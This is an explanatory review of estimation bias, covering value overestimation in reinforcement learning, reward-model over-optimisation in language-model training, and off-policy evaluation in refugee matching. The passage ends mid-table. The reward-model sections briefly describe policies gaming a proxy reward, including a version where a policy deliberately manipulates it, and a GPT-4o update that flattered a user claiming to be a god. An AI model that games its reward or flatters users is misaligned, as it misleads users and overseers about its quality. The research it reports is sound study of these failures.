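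Overestimation also depends on the network's learning rate. In *An Investigation Into the Effect of the Learning Rate on Overestimation Bias*, Chen, Schomaker and Wiering (2021) trained small networks to solve mazes and found that Q-learning overestimated at high learning rates but not at low ones. Double Q-learning became much less stable at high rates and sometimes still overestimated at very low ones. Lowering the rate during training improved both algorithms.

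### The minimum of two critics

A robot that controls the torque in each joint has a continuous range of actions, so it cannot compare them all. *Actor-critic* methods therefore train two networks, a critic that estimates action values and an actor that outputs an action. In the methods discussed here, training adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate.

The target then contains the value of the actor's chosen action instead of an explicit maximum. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that overestimation can arise anyway. Imagine two small updates of equal length to the same actor, one that follows the critic's estimate Q̂ and one that follows the true value Q. Call the resulting policies π₁ and π₂. The first update is the better one by the critic's estimate and the second is the better one in truth.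 If the critic doesn't underestimate π₂ on average, then

Q̂(π₁) ≥ Q̂(π₂) ≥ Q(π₂) ≥ Q(π₁),

so the critic's average estimate for the policy that training actually produces is at least as high as its true value. The bias from one small update may be tiny, but the next update uses the biased critic. On two simulated walking tasks, Fujimoto and colleagues compared a standard actor-critic method's estimates with the returns its policy actually earned, and found clear overestimation.

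The Double DQN target helped little, because the actor changes slowly and the current and older networks were too similar. Two critics, each with its own actor, did better, but they learned from the same stored experience and from each other's estimates, so their errors were still related. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore used the lower of the two estimates:

target = R + γ × min[Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)],

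where a′ is the actor's choice in s′. The minimum of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them, so this target deducts more where the critics differ more. If both critics are unbiased for a given action, with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the minimum is 0.56 too low on average.

They combined this target with less frequent actor updates and a small amount of noise in the target actions, and called the algorithm TD3. The table shows average returns over ten runs on four simulated robots.

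| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| With the Double Q-learning target instead | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| With the Double DQN target instead | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

Taking the minimum helped considerably on three robots but did not help on HalfCheetah. When Fujimoto and colleagues added only the minimum to their baseline, the return rose from 564 to 3,819 on Ant but fell from 8,401 to 6,470 on HalfCheetah.

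### The cost of underestimation

Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimation far preferable to overestimation. Policy updates move the actor towards actions that the critic overvalues, which carries the error into later updates, but away from actions that the critic undervalues.

An underestimate can last because an agent that undervalues an action may rarely try it again. An agent that overvalues an action will try it and may learn from the result, unless it is learning from a fixed dataset. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Maxmin Q-learning* by having an agent choose between a certain reward of 0 and moving to a second state, where eight actions gave very noisy rewards with the same average. When that average was above zero, Q-learning found the best policy fastest and Double Q-learning settled on a worse one. When it was below zero, both found the best policy, but Double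 Q-learning was faster.

Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, found that underestimation can also sustain itself through bootstrapping. In their example, the agent starts in a state where it can stay for a reward of 1.1 per step, or leave for a state that gives 1 per step for ever. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying is worth 110 and leaving is worth 100. Each update adds uniform noise between −1 and 1 to the estimates.

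Suppose the agent currently values the first state at 100.16. Staying then seems worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16, or 100.26, and leaving seems worth 100. This gap is small compared with the noise, so the agent picks staying only 62 percent of the time. The average value of its choices is 100 + 0.62 × 0.26, or 100.16, so updates leave the estimate unchanged on average, although the true gap is 10. The same is true of an estimate at the correct value, 110, or at an intermediate value, 101.16. On average, updates move estimates below 101.16 towards 100.16 and estimates above it towards 110. Ren and colleagues compare the wrong solutions to saddle points, which are flat places where an optimiser can linger until random variation moves it away. They report the same problem when using the minimum of two critics in a slightly modified example.

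Ordinary Q-learning does no better in this example. The second state has two equally good actions, so the maximum adds an average of 1/3 at each step, and bootstrapping raises that state's value from 100 to 133.3. This makes leaving look far better than it is. Solving the same equations for Q-learning gives the first state a value of about 133.5, and the agent chooses to stay only about 60 percent of the time. Unlike Double Q-learning, Q-learning has no stable solution at the correct value. Both kinds of bias can make the worse action look better, but overestimation does more damage in this example because it is uneven.

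### Methods that adjust the bias

Lan and colleagues' Maxmin Q-learning keeps N estimates of each action's value, takes the lowest estimate for each action, and then takes the maximum over actions. Increasing N lowers the target. For five equally good actions with independent uniform errors between −ε and ε, their formula gives the following average bias, before multiplying by the discount factor.

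| Number of estimates N | Average bias |
|---|---|
| 1 (Q-learning) | +0.67ε |
| 2 | +0.26ε |
| 3 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −0.18ε |
| 8 | −0.52ε |

Three estimates happen to remove the bias here, but with only two actions, two estimates already make it slightly negative. The right number also depends on how close the actions are in value, which varies from state to state, and ε grows with N if the estimates share the data. Lan and colleagues chose N separately for each task in their experiments.

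*ADDQ* (Döring, Wille and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the correction within a task. The agent learns a distribution of possible returns for each action instead of just an average. If an action's returns vary much more than those of the other actions in the same state, the target gives 75 percent weight to the Double Q-learning value and 25 percent to the Q-learning value. If they vary much less, the weights are reversed, and in between they are equal. The aim is to reduce differences in overestimation between actions, since a bias common to all of them does no harm. On ten Atari games, the method did better overall than either method it combines. On simulated robots it also improved on both, but did much worse than taking the minimum of two critics.

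Recent actor-critic work takes similar approaches. TD3 can underestimate action values, so *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) uses one adjustable setting to move the critic between underestimation and overestimation. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) lowers the critic's target by an amount that depends on the variance of its estimates. All these methods still require choosing how much to correct, and the results on HalfCheetah and Ant suggest that no single choice suits every task.

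### Critics that serve only as a baseline

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, also trains a critic, but this critic predicts the current policy's average return from a state. Its training target reflects the actions the policy took and doesn't select the highest estimate. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) illustrates the difference by adding zero-mean noise to the action values in the target. When the target used the maximum over actions, learning was faster but the estimates settled above the optimal values. If the target instead averages over the policy's actions, the noise still averages to zero.

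PPO uses the critic's prediction V(s) as a *baseline*, which it subtracts from the return to judge whether an action did better than expected. Any error in V(s) is the same for every action in that state, so it cancels out of the expected policy gradient. A baseline that is 10 points too high makes every action look 10 points worse, which adds noise to the updates but does not favour any action on average.

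PPO often also uses the critic to estimate the rewards that follow the next few steps. Errors in that estimate can differ between actions and bias the gradient, although PPO does not take a maximum that would select the positive errors. Even a perfect baseline would not remove repeatable errors in the reward itself, because the returns already contain them.

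## Measurements of over-optimisation in language-model training

Measuring true reward with human labellers at many strengths of optimisation is expensive, because the differences are so small that each measurement needs many judgements. Researchers therefore often use a reward model instead.

### The gold-reward-model design

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced a design that many later experiments have copied:

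1. The experimenters choose a fixed *gold reward model* and treat its scores as true reward.
2. The reference policy writes pairs of responses, and the one with the higher gold score counts as the better of the two.
3. A second reward model, the *proxy*, learns from these labels. Its score is the reward estimate.
4. Best-of-n or reinforcement learning optimises the policy against the proxy alone.
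5. The gold model scores the optimised policy's responses.

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models on human feedback. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The team generated 100,000 comparisons and kept a tenth for validation. They shifted all the scores so that the reference policy's average was zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

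The labels contained no noise, because they always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred. The proxy's errors therefore came from its limited size and data. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that experimenters usually choose a gold model much larger than the proxy, to imitate human preferences that are too complex for a network to capture fully.

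With this design, experimenters know both r and r̂ for every response, so they can see directly whether r falls, but not whether people would agree with the gold model. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, best-of-n picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes damaging passing vehicles, which the gold model scored slightly higher, at 0.55.

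Gao and colleagues call this gap between the labels and what people want the main limitation of their work. Human labels have the same problem, since labellers may prefer a response that only appears to do what they want. Gao and colleagues add that reward models are substantially correlated with one another, so results from the synthetic setting may not carry over to real settings. For example, a proxy might match another network's judgements more easily than people's.

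### The fitted curves

With both optimisation methods, gold reward rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and fitted two formulas:

- best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial gain in gold reward per unit of d, and β determines how quickly that gain falls as d grows. This β is different from the penalty coefficient in the KL-penalised objective. If β were 0, gold reward would rise linearly with d, as it does when true reward and error are independent and normal.

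The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where gold reward is α²/(4β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats and corresponds to n ≈ 147.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
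| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

On this curve, a developer who stopped at n = 10 would get 83 percent of the best possible gain. Gold reward would not return to its starting value until n reached about 24 million. True reward can therefore fall over a wide range of n while the policy is still better than before optimisation.

The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak is at a KL divergence (d²) of 7.4 nats, with a gold reward of 1.36. If β falls to 0.4, the peak moves to 20.1 nats and the gold reward there rises to 1.79. A small change in β can therefore greatly change how far the policy can move before gold reward starts to fall.

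Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it on a run up to n = 60,000, where it predicted the gold scores well. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right near the starting point, because its slope there is infinite. The versions they tried with a finite initial slope extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve gold reward and to over-optimise. A policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, and these changes still add to the divergence. The two methods looked more alike when compared at the same proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in gold reward. A divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

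### The size of the models and the amount of data

Larger proxies led to higher gold rewards. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, while β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. They also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation. However, the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

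Training proxies on more comparisons also raised gold reward and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating a small dataset did not make up for its size. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the validation loss at 0.684, close to the 0.693 of random guessing, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

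Gao and colleagues did not find a simple rule for how the coefficients changed with the amount of data. In 2026 Aouad and colleagues looked for one with newer models. Their gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.3, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold reward at any n, the number of responses the proxy chose from.

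For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1 percent for a line in M. A line in log M explained 99.0 percent, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from the line in √(log M). For the two larger proxies, the test favoured √(log M) when the labels had no noise.

Under either formula, extra data brings rapidly diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 6,000 raises √(log M) by 0.42, and going from 6,000 to 60,000 raises it by only 0.37. The pattern also held, though a little less closely, when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

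These peaks are the best results a developer could have achieved by using the gold scores to choose n. Without those scores, a developer would have to guess n. Aouad and colleagues also tested an approximation of the optimal KL-penalised policy, which reweights sampled responses, and found the same pattern. They did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, which they list as future work along with human preferences.

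### The KL penalty and fresh comparisons

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in their main reinforcement-learning runs. When they added penalties of different sizes, gold reward still depended only on the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy, so the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which made the overestimation larger.

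Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, says instead that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence, though training may take longer to reach that divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO, the algorithm they used, also limits how fast the policy moves away from its own recent versions. This limit slowed the growth of the divergence and seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, but they could not explain why.

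Their formula also suggests a benefit from collecting fresh comparisons and training a new proxy during optimisation. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the distances add up, and α and β stay the same. Each round then adds (d/k) × [α − β log(d/k)], so the total is

d(α − β log d + β log k).

The extra gain from k rounds over a single round is βd log k. With β = 0.5 and d = 2.72, four rounds would add 1.88 to the gold reward. This calculation is least reliable for large k, because each round then covers only the short initial stretch where the formula is wrong. Gao and colleagues predicted this gain but did not run the experiment.

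### Separating regression to the mean from other failures

Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients using four versions of Goodhart's law. In the regressional version, selection favours independent noise as well as quality. This cannot by itself make gold reward fall if the noise and the gold scores are both normally distributed. Gold reward did fall, so either the noise was of a different kind or another effect contributed.

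They attribute most of the fall to *extremal Goodhart*, in which optimisation produces responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy would learn to reward length, even beyond the point where extra length stops helping.

The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d, so Gao and colleagues treat the difference between its slope and α as regression to the mean, and the β term as mostly extremal failure. If the proxy score rises by 1.3 per unit of d in the best-of-n example, where α = 1 and β = 0.25, then regression to the mean accounts for a gap of 0.3d between the proxy and true scores, and mostly extremal failure accounts for a further 0.25d².

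| d | Proxy score | Gold reward | Gap from regression | Gap from the β term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 2.25 |

Regression to the mean accounts for more than half of the overestimation at d = 1, but less than a third at d = 3.

This split is only approximate. A straight line did not fit the proxy scores well, and noise that is heavy-tailed or depends on true reward could also bend the gold curve downwards. The causal version of Goodhart's law would look like regression in these data. For example, if informative answers tend to be both long and good, a proxy may learn to reward length, and optimisation will then produce longer answers that are no better.

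In the fourth version, *adversarial*, the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the fitted curves might not hold for models that could.

### Training directly on preferences

Some methods train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rearranging the formula for the optimal KL-penalised policy gives a response's reward as β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt, where β is again the coefficient of the KL penalty. The shared term cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which depends only on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. DPO can therefore use the log-ratio term as an implicit reward and adjust the policy's weights to make the labellers' choices as probable as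 possible.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of β. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the dataset's, over 256 held-out prompts.

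For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the final divergence increased. When β was small, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse during the same pass. The 1-billion-parameter models over-optimised almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. Correcting for length did not eliminate over-optimisation, so longer summaries do not fully explain the decline.

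Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The results therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't favour either of Gao and colleagues' formulas over the other.

DPO never scores new responses during training, so it cannot search for a proxy's mistakes as reinforcement learning does. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the small number of responses that the comparisons cover. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and two labellers disagree about which of the first two is better. If the reference policy gives those two the same probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the new policy also gives them equal probabilities. The new policy could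 give each 50 percent, or give each 1 percent and the third 98 percent, even though nobody has compared the third with anything.

In a small artificial task with one labelled comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the training data, and the probability of the preferred sequence could also fall. Some of this movement may be necessary, because in the summary experiments the win rate at first improved as preferred responses became less likely.

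GPT-4 is also a proxy for human judgement, and it did not provide the training labels here, so some of the decline could reflect differences between its preferences and those of the labellers. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, so small differences between individual runs mean little.

### Whether accuracy predicts the optimised policy's quality

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it agrees with labelled comparisons. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether this accuracy predicts the quality of a policy optimised against the model. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, randomly reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90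 pairs.

For each pair, they calculated how much of the possible improvement the proxy had achieved:

(gold reward after optimising the proxy − starting gold reward) / (gold reward after optimising the gold model − starting gold reward).

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. A value of 1 would mean that the proxies were in the same order on both measures. Proxies with similar accuracy could still produce policies of quite different quality. Accuracy was an especially poor predictor for PPO on mathematics, where the correlation between accuracy on comparisons and the policy's results on prompts was only 0.15.

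The most informative test comparisons also depended on the optimisation method. Accuracy was most informative for best-of-n when the preferred responses came from the middle of the gold ranking and the rejected ones from lower down, and for PPO when the preferred responses came from near the top. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimises more aggressively, so errors among very good responses matter more. Testing five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO only from 0.64 to 0.67.

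With independent normal errors, accuracy would be enough to predict how much of a measured gain is real. Wen and colleagues calculate the relationship numerically, but it also has a simple form. If w is the real share of the gain, s²/(s² + σ²), then

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√w)/π.

An accuracy of 75 percent would mean that half of the apparent gain is real, and an accuracy of 90 percent would mean that about 90 percent of it is. Some of the measured results did not fit this relationship. When the gold model was trained on unaltered labels, gold reward hardly fell under any proxy. When it was trained on data with 15 percent of the labels reversed, gold reward fell under nearly every proxy, even at similar accuracy.

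Because all ten models shared a starting point and differed mainly in their label noise, these correlations may not apply to reward models built in different ways. In direct preference training, Rafailov and colleagues found no visible relationship between the accuracy of the implicit reward and the win rate among models of the same size. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of data.

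Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, also report that scores on existing reward-model benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of optimised policies. They recommend pairing correct and incorrect responses that otherwise differ little, making many comparisons across a wide range of responses, and using responses from several models. But they found that a benchmark designed to track over-optimisation extremely closely can predict performance less well on some tasks, so they recommend using the degree of over-optimisation to help design benchmarks, without making it the only goal.

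### Hidden-state norms as a possible cause

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace part of the problem to how a reward model computes its score. The network turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get the score. Doubling every number in the hidden state doubles its length as a vector without changing its direction, and also doubles the score.

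Bradley-Terry training keeps rewarding a wider gap between two responses' scores even after the model ranks them correctly. A gap of 2 gives the preferred response a probability of 88 percent, and a gap of 4 gives it 98 percent. Increasing the lengths, or *norms*, of the hidden-state vectors can widen the gap. Hong and colleagues report that this training makes the norms vary excessively, and they call this the main source of over-optimisation.

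The remedy penalises the model when the scores in a training batch do not sum to zero, which discourages extreme scores and reduces the variation in norms. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the method improved accuracy on complex preference tasks by more than 5 percent over the best existing models of that size. After reinforcement learning, responses on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark, were 40 percent shorter and the win rate was 7 percent higher.

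Hong and colleagues define over-optimisation differently from Gao and colleagues. They call a reward model over-optimised if its accuracy improves on familiar prompts and responses but worsens on new ones, which is closer to overfitting. They test new prompts, responses from new models, and both together. The improvement after reinforcement learning suggests that the two problems are related, but it does not alone show that the norms were the cause, because the penalty changes the scores as well as the norms.

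*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) compares the policy's hidden states for groups of eight over-optimised and eight normal responses, and finds clear differences in how similar the states are. It proposes giving this information to the reward model during training so that the reward model can adapt as the policy changes.

### Tests against human preferences and checkable answers

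Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022) that used human comparisons instead of a gold model's labels. They split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of the two models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the policy's score from that model no longer carried over to its score from the other.

This test can detect errors that come from one half of the data, but not errors that both halves share. For example, if labellers tend to prefer agreement, both models will learn to reward it. Lambert describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic. When a user claimed to be both a god and a prophet, it praised the claim as "incredibly powerful". Lambert says that preference data can encourage this by giving too much weight to being supportive.

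For tasks with checkable answers, a program can supply the true reward, as in the best-of-n tests by Gui and colleagues. Declines were rare in those tests, but the tests did not train a policy against the reward models, so they do not rule out a decline under reinforcement learning.

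## Estimating an optimised policy's true reward

Chatbot developers can measure a new policy by sampling fresh responses and asking people to grade them. Other decision makers have only the records of an earlier policy. A resettlement agency cannot resettle refugees again to see how many would have found work in different cities, so it must estimate that number from the placements it made. Statisticians call this *off-policy evaluation*.

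Suppose each record holds a person's characteristics x, the action A that the earlier policy took and the outcome Y. The new policy would take action g(x). Its value is the average of r(x, g(x)), where r(x, a) is the average outcome of action a for people with characteristics x.

### Scoring the policy with a model

The simplest method fits a model r̂(x, a) to the records, picks the action with the highest prediction for each person and reports the average prediction:

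model-based estimate = average of r̂(x, g(x)).

The winner's curse applies here because the policy picks actions for their high r̂.

Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that fitted a model to data, optimised a decision with it and reported the gain. Of the 55 they found, 53 used model-based evaluation, and 35 of those scored the policy with the same model that had produced it. Nine reported confidence intervals, none of which accounted for the optimisation. The screening favoured papers whose abstracts claimed an improvement, so the proportions may not hold for other research. The survey also can't show how many of the reported gains were inflated.

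### Splitting the data

One remedy is to choose the policy with one part of the data and evaluate it with another, as the double estimator does in Q-learning. The noise in the second part then does not affect the choice.

Splitting the records in half leaves less data for each task, which makes the evaluation's standard error about 41 percent larger and a poor choice of policy more likely. A full split for model-based evaluation needs four samples, because choosing the policy and evaluating it each require one sample to train a model and another to apply it to.

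Even a full split gives an estimate that is right on average only if the evaluation would be right on average for any fixed policy. Bastani and colleagues' main result is that splitting removes bias from random noise, but not bias from regularisation or from a model that is too simple (*misspecification*). Two models trained on separate samples can still share an error, as can two reward models.

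### A model that is too simple

Their first example has a treatment whose strength t can be anything from 0 to 1. The outcome rises in a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 0.9, then drops in a straight line to 0 at t = 1. The data are ideal, with random treatment strengths, no noise and an unlimited number of records. An analyst fits a line through the origin, r̂ = βt, and least squares gives

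β = E[t × r(t)] / E[t²] = (1.9/6) / (1/3) = 0.95.

The mean squared error is only 0.0325. The line is highest at t = 1, so the policy picks t = 1, where the model predicts 0.95 and the true outcome is 0.

The random treatments in the records had an average outcome of 0.5, so the analyst would report a gain of 0.45 from a policy that actually loses 0.5. Choosing t = 0.9 would have given an outcome of 1.

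A second sample would produce the same line, so it would not reveal the problem. Checking the average error would not reveal it either, because the predictions are slightly too low overall. The line is below the true outcome for every t up to about 0.91 and above it only in the last 9 percent of the range, which is where the optimised policy lies.

Higher accuracy would not necessarily help either. With the peak at 0.9, the line explains 61 percent of the variance in outcomes. Moving the peak to 0.99 raises this to 96 percent and cuts the mean squared error to 0.0033, but the overestimation at t = 1 grows to 0.995. A plot of these outcomes would show the drop at once, but such a region is much harder to spot when there are dozens of characteristics and actions.

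### A model with regularisation

A more flexible model could have fitted the drop, but flexible models usually need regularisation. In Bastani and colleagues' second example, regularisation produces a false gain even though the model can represent the truth.

Refugees go to location A or location B, and each has one characteristic x, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average outcome is bx in both locations, where b is a positive number, so every assignment is equally good. The model is

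r̂ = β₁t + β₂x + β₃tx,

where t is 0 for A and 1 for B. The correct coefficients are 0, b and 0.

Nearly everyone in the records went to B, where tx and x are equal, so the data determine the sum β₂ + β₃ but give little information about either coefficient alone. Ridge regression, a common form of regularisation, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. The sum of squares is b² if one coefficient takes all of b and b²/2 if each takes half, so ridge regression divides b equally. The model then correctly predicts bx in B but wrongly predicts bx/2 in A.

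For anyone with a negative x, A now looks better than B. The policy sends those people to A and everyone else to B, and the model predicts an average outcome of

0.40b − 0.20b = 0.20b.

The true average is 0. A model trained on a second sample would divide b in the same way and confirm the false gain. Its predictions would also look accurate on held-out records, because hardly anyone in them went to A.

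If the share of people in A stayed fixed, enough data would correct the model. The false gain persists as the sample grows only because the proof makes A ever rarer and keeps the penalty strong relative to the number of people in A. The example therefore shows a risk with rare actions in finite samples.

### Weighting the recorded outcomes

*Inverse probability weighting* (IPW) does not need a model of outcomes. It uses only the people for whom the earlier policy happened to take the action that the new policy recommends, and gives more weight to those whose action was less likely:

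IPW estimate = average of 1[A = g(x)] × Y / p(A | x).

Here 1[A = g(x)] is 1 if the actions match and 0 if they don't, and p(A | x) is the probability that the earlier policy would take that action. A match happens with probability p, and dividing by p cancels this out, so each person contributes r(x, g(x)) on average. The estimate is unbiased under four conditions:

- The analyst knows the probabilities. If the analyst has to estimate them, the records must include everything that influenced both the action and the outcome.
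- The earlier policy had some chance of taking every action that the new policy recommends.
- The outcomes used in the evaluation played no part in choosing the new policy.
- One person's action does not affect another person's outcome.

The policy in the treatment-strength example fails the second condition, because practically no record has t exactly equal to 1. IPW could evaluate a similar policy that picks t at random between 0.99 and 1. It would weight the 1 percent of records in that range by 100, and its estimate would average the true value, 0.05. The model predicts about 0.945 for the same policy.

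The *doubly robust* form, also called augmented IPW, starts with the model's prediction and corrects it with the weighted records:

doubly robust estimate = average of { r̂(x, g(x)) + 1[A = g(x)] × (Y − r̂(x, A)) / p(A | x) }.

Suppose the model predicts 60 percent employment under the new policy, the true rate is 40 percent, and one person in ten has a matching record. Among the matches, employment is on average 20 percentage points below the predictions. The matches make up a tenth of the sample and each has a weight of ten, so the correction is −20 points and the estimate is 40 percent.

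If the analyst knows the probabilities and trained the model on other data, this estimate is unbiased however poor the model is, and a better model only reduces the variance. If the probabilities are wrong but the model is right, the estimate still approaches the policy's true reward as the sample grows.

Both methods become imprecise when matches are rare. With 43 equally likely locations, only about 23 people in 1,000 would have a matching record. An employment rate of 34 percent among 23 people has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Unequal probabilities can make this worse, since a match at a location that received one person in 200 has a weight of 200. The problem is far worse for a heavily optimised language model, because a sample from the reference policy would contain very few of the responses that the optimised model usually gives.

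### The dispute over refugee matching

Both the bias of the model-based method and the variance of IPW appear in Bastani and colleagues' simulation of refugee matching. Each synthetic refugee's chance of employment is the average of a personal effect and a location effect. Every location has a fixed number of places, all filled, so moving one person to a better location means moving someone else to a worse one, and the expected number of people in work stays the same.

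The researchers trained three kinds of model on 33,000 synthetic refugees and used each to reassign test groups of 1,000 among 43 locations. Boosted decision trees, the kind of model used in the original matching study, produced the false gain of around 60 percent. A regularised logistic regression and a set of random forests predicted smaller gains, which were also false. IPW was right on average, but its estimates varied too much to show whether any one policy worked.

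Retraining the evaluation model on resampled data did not reliably solve the problem. The regression was at least as biased as before, the boosted trees were less biased, and the forests lost most of their bias, though they remained badly biased in other versions of the simulation. Bastani and colleagues consider this "medium data" range the most dangerous, because there are enough records to train a model that looks accurate but too few for IPW to reveal its errors.

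Before publishing, they sent their criticism to the teams behind two refugee-matching studies. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded by re-evaluating the assignments from their 2018 study. They argue that the resettlement agency had placed these refugees in ways unrelated to their expected employment, so the placement probabilities can be estimated from its past placements. The actual employment rate was 33.7 percent. The table gives the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals. For the last column, the researchers combined all locations that received under 1 percent of refugees into one.

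| Method | Original assignment | Small locations combined |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 13.2 | 12.5 |
| IPW | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| Doubly robust, weighted by observed match rates | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) | 14.7 (5.1 to 24.3) |

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the 2018 results. The estimates are not what one would expect if the whole gain were false, and four of the six intervals exclude zero. But all six estimates use the same refugees, so they do not independently confirm one another, and they leave the size of the gain very uncertain. The model-based figure of 13.2 could be anywhere from 17.7 points too high to 10.4 points too low, according to the doubly robust interval for the original assignment.

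A second analysis used data from all of 2016, which partly overlap with the first dataset, and a different kind of model. The model-based estimate of the gain was 8.4 points and the doubly robust estimate was 8.5, but the IPW estimate was 4.3, with an interval from −7.0 to 15.7.

Regularisation can bias the estimated gain in either direction. Bansak and colleagues suggest that it may have made their models' estimates conservative. If it pulled the predictions for different locations towards one another, the models would underestimate the benefit of a good match. In the ridge example, regularisation instead produced a predicted difference between locations where none existed.

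### Correcting the winner's estimate

When the options form a short list and each has an unbiased estimate, as in a randomised trial of several treatments, an analyst can correct for selection without holding back any data. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2021) derives the correction from the distribution of an option's estimate, given that the option was selected.

Suppose two treatments have estimates with independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. The winner scores 2.0 and the runner-up 1.5. The winner would have lost with any score below 1.5, so its score comes from a normal distribution with everything below 1.5 cut off. The corrected estimate is the true value for which 2.0 is the median of this truncated distribution. The table shows how much this estimate depends on the runner-up's score.

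| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate for a winner that scored 2.0 |
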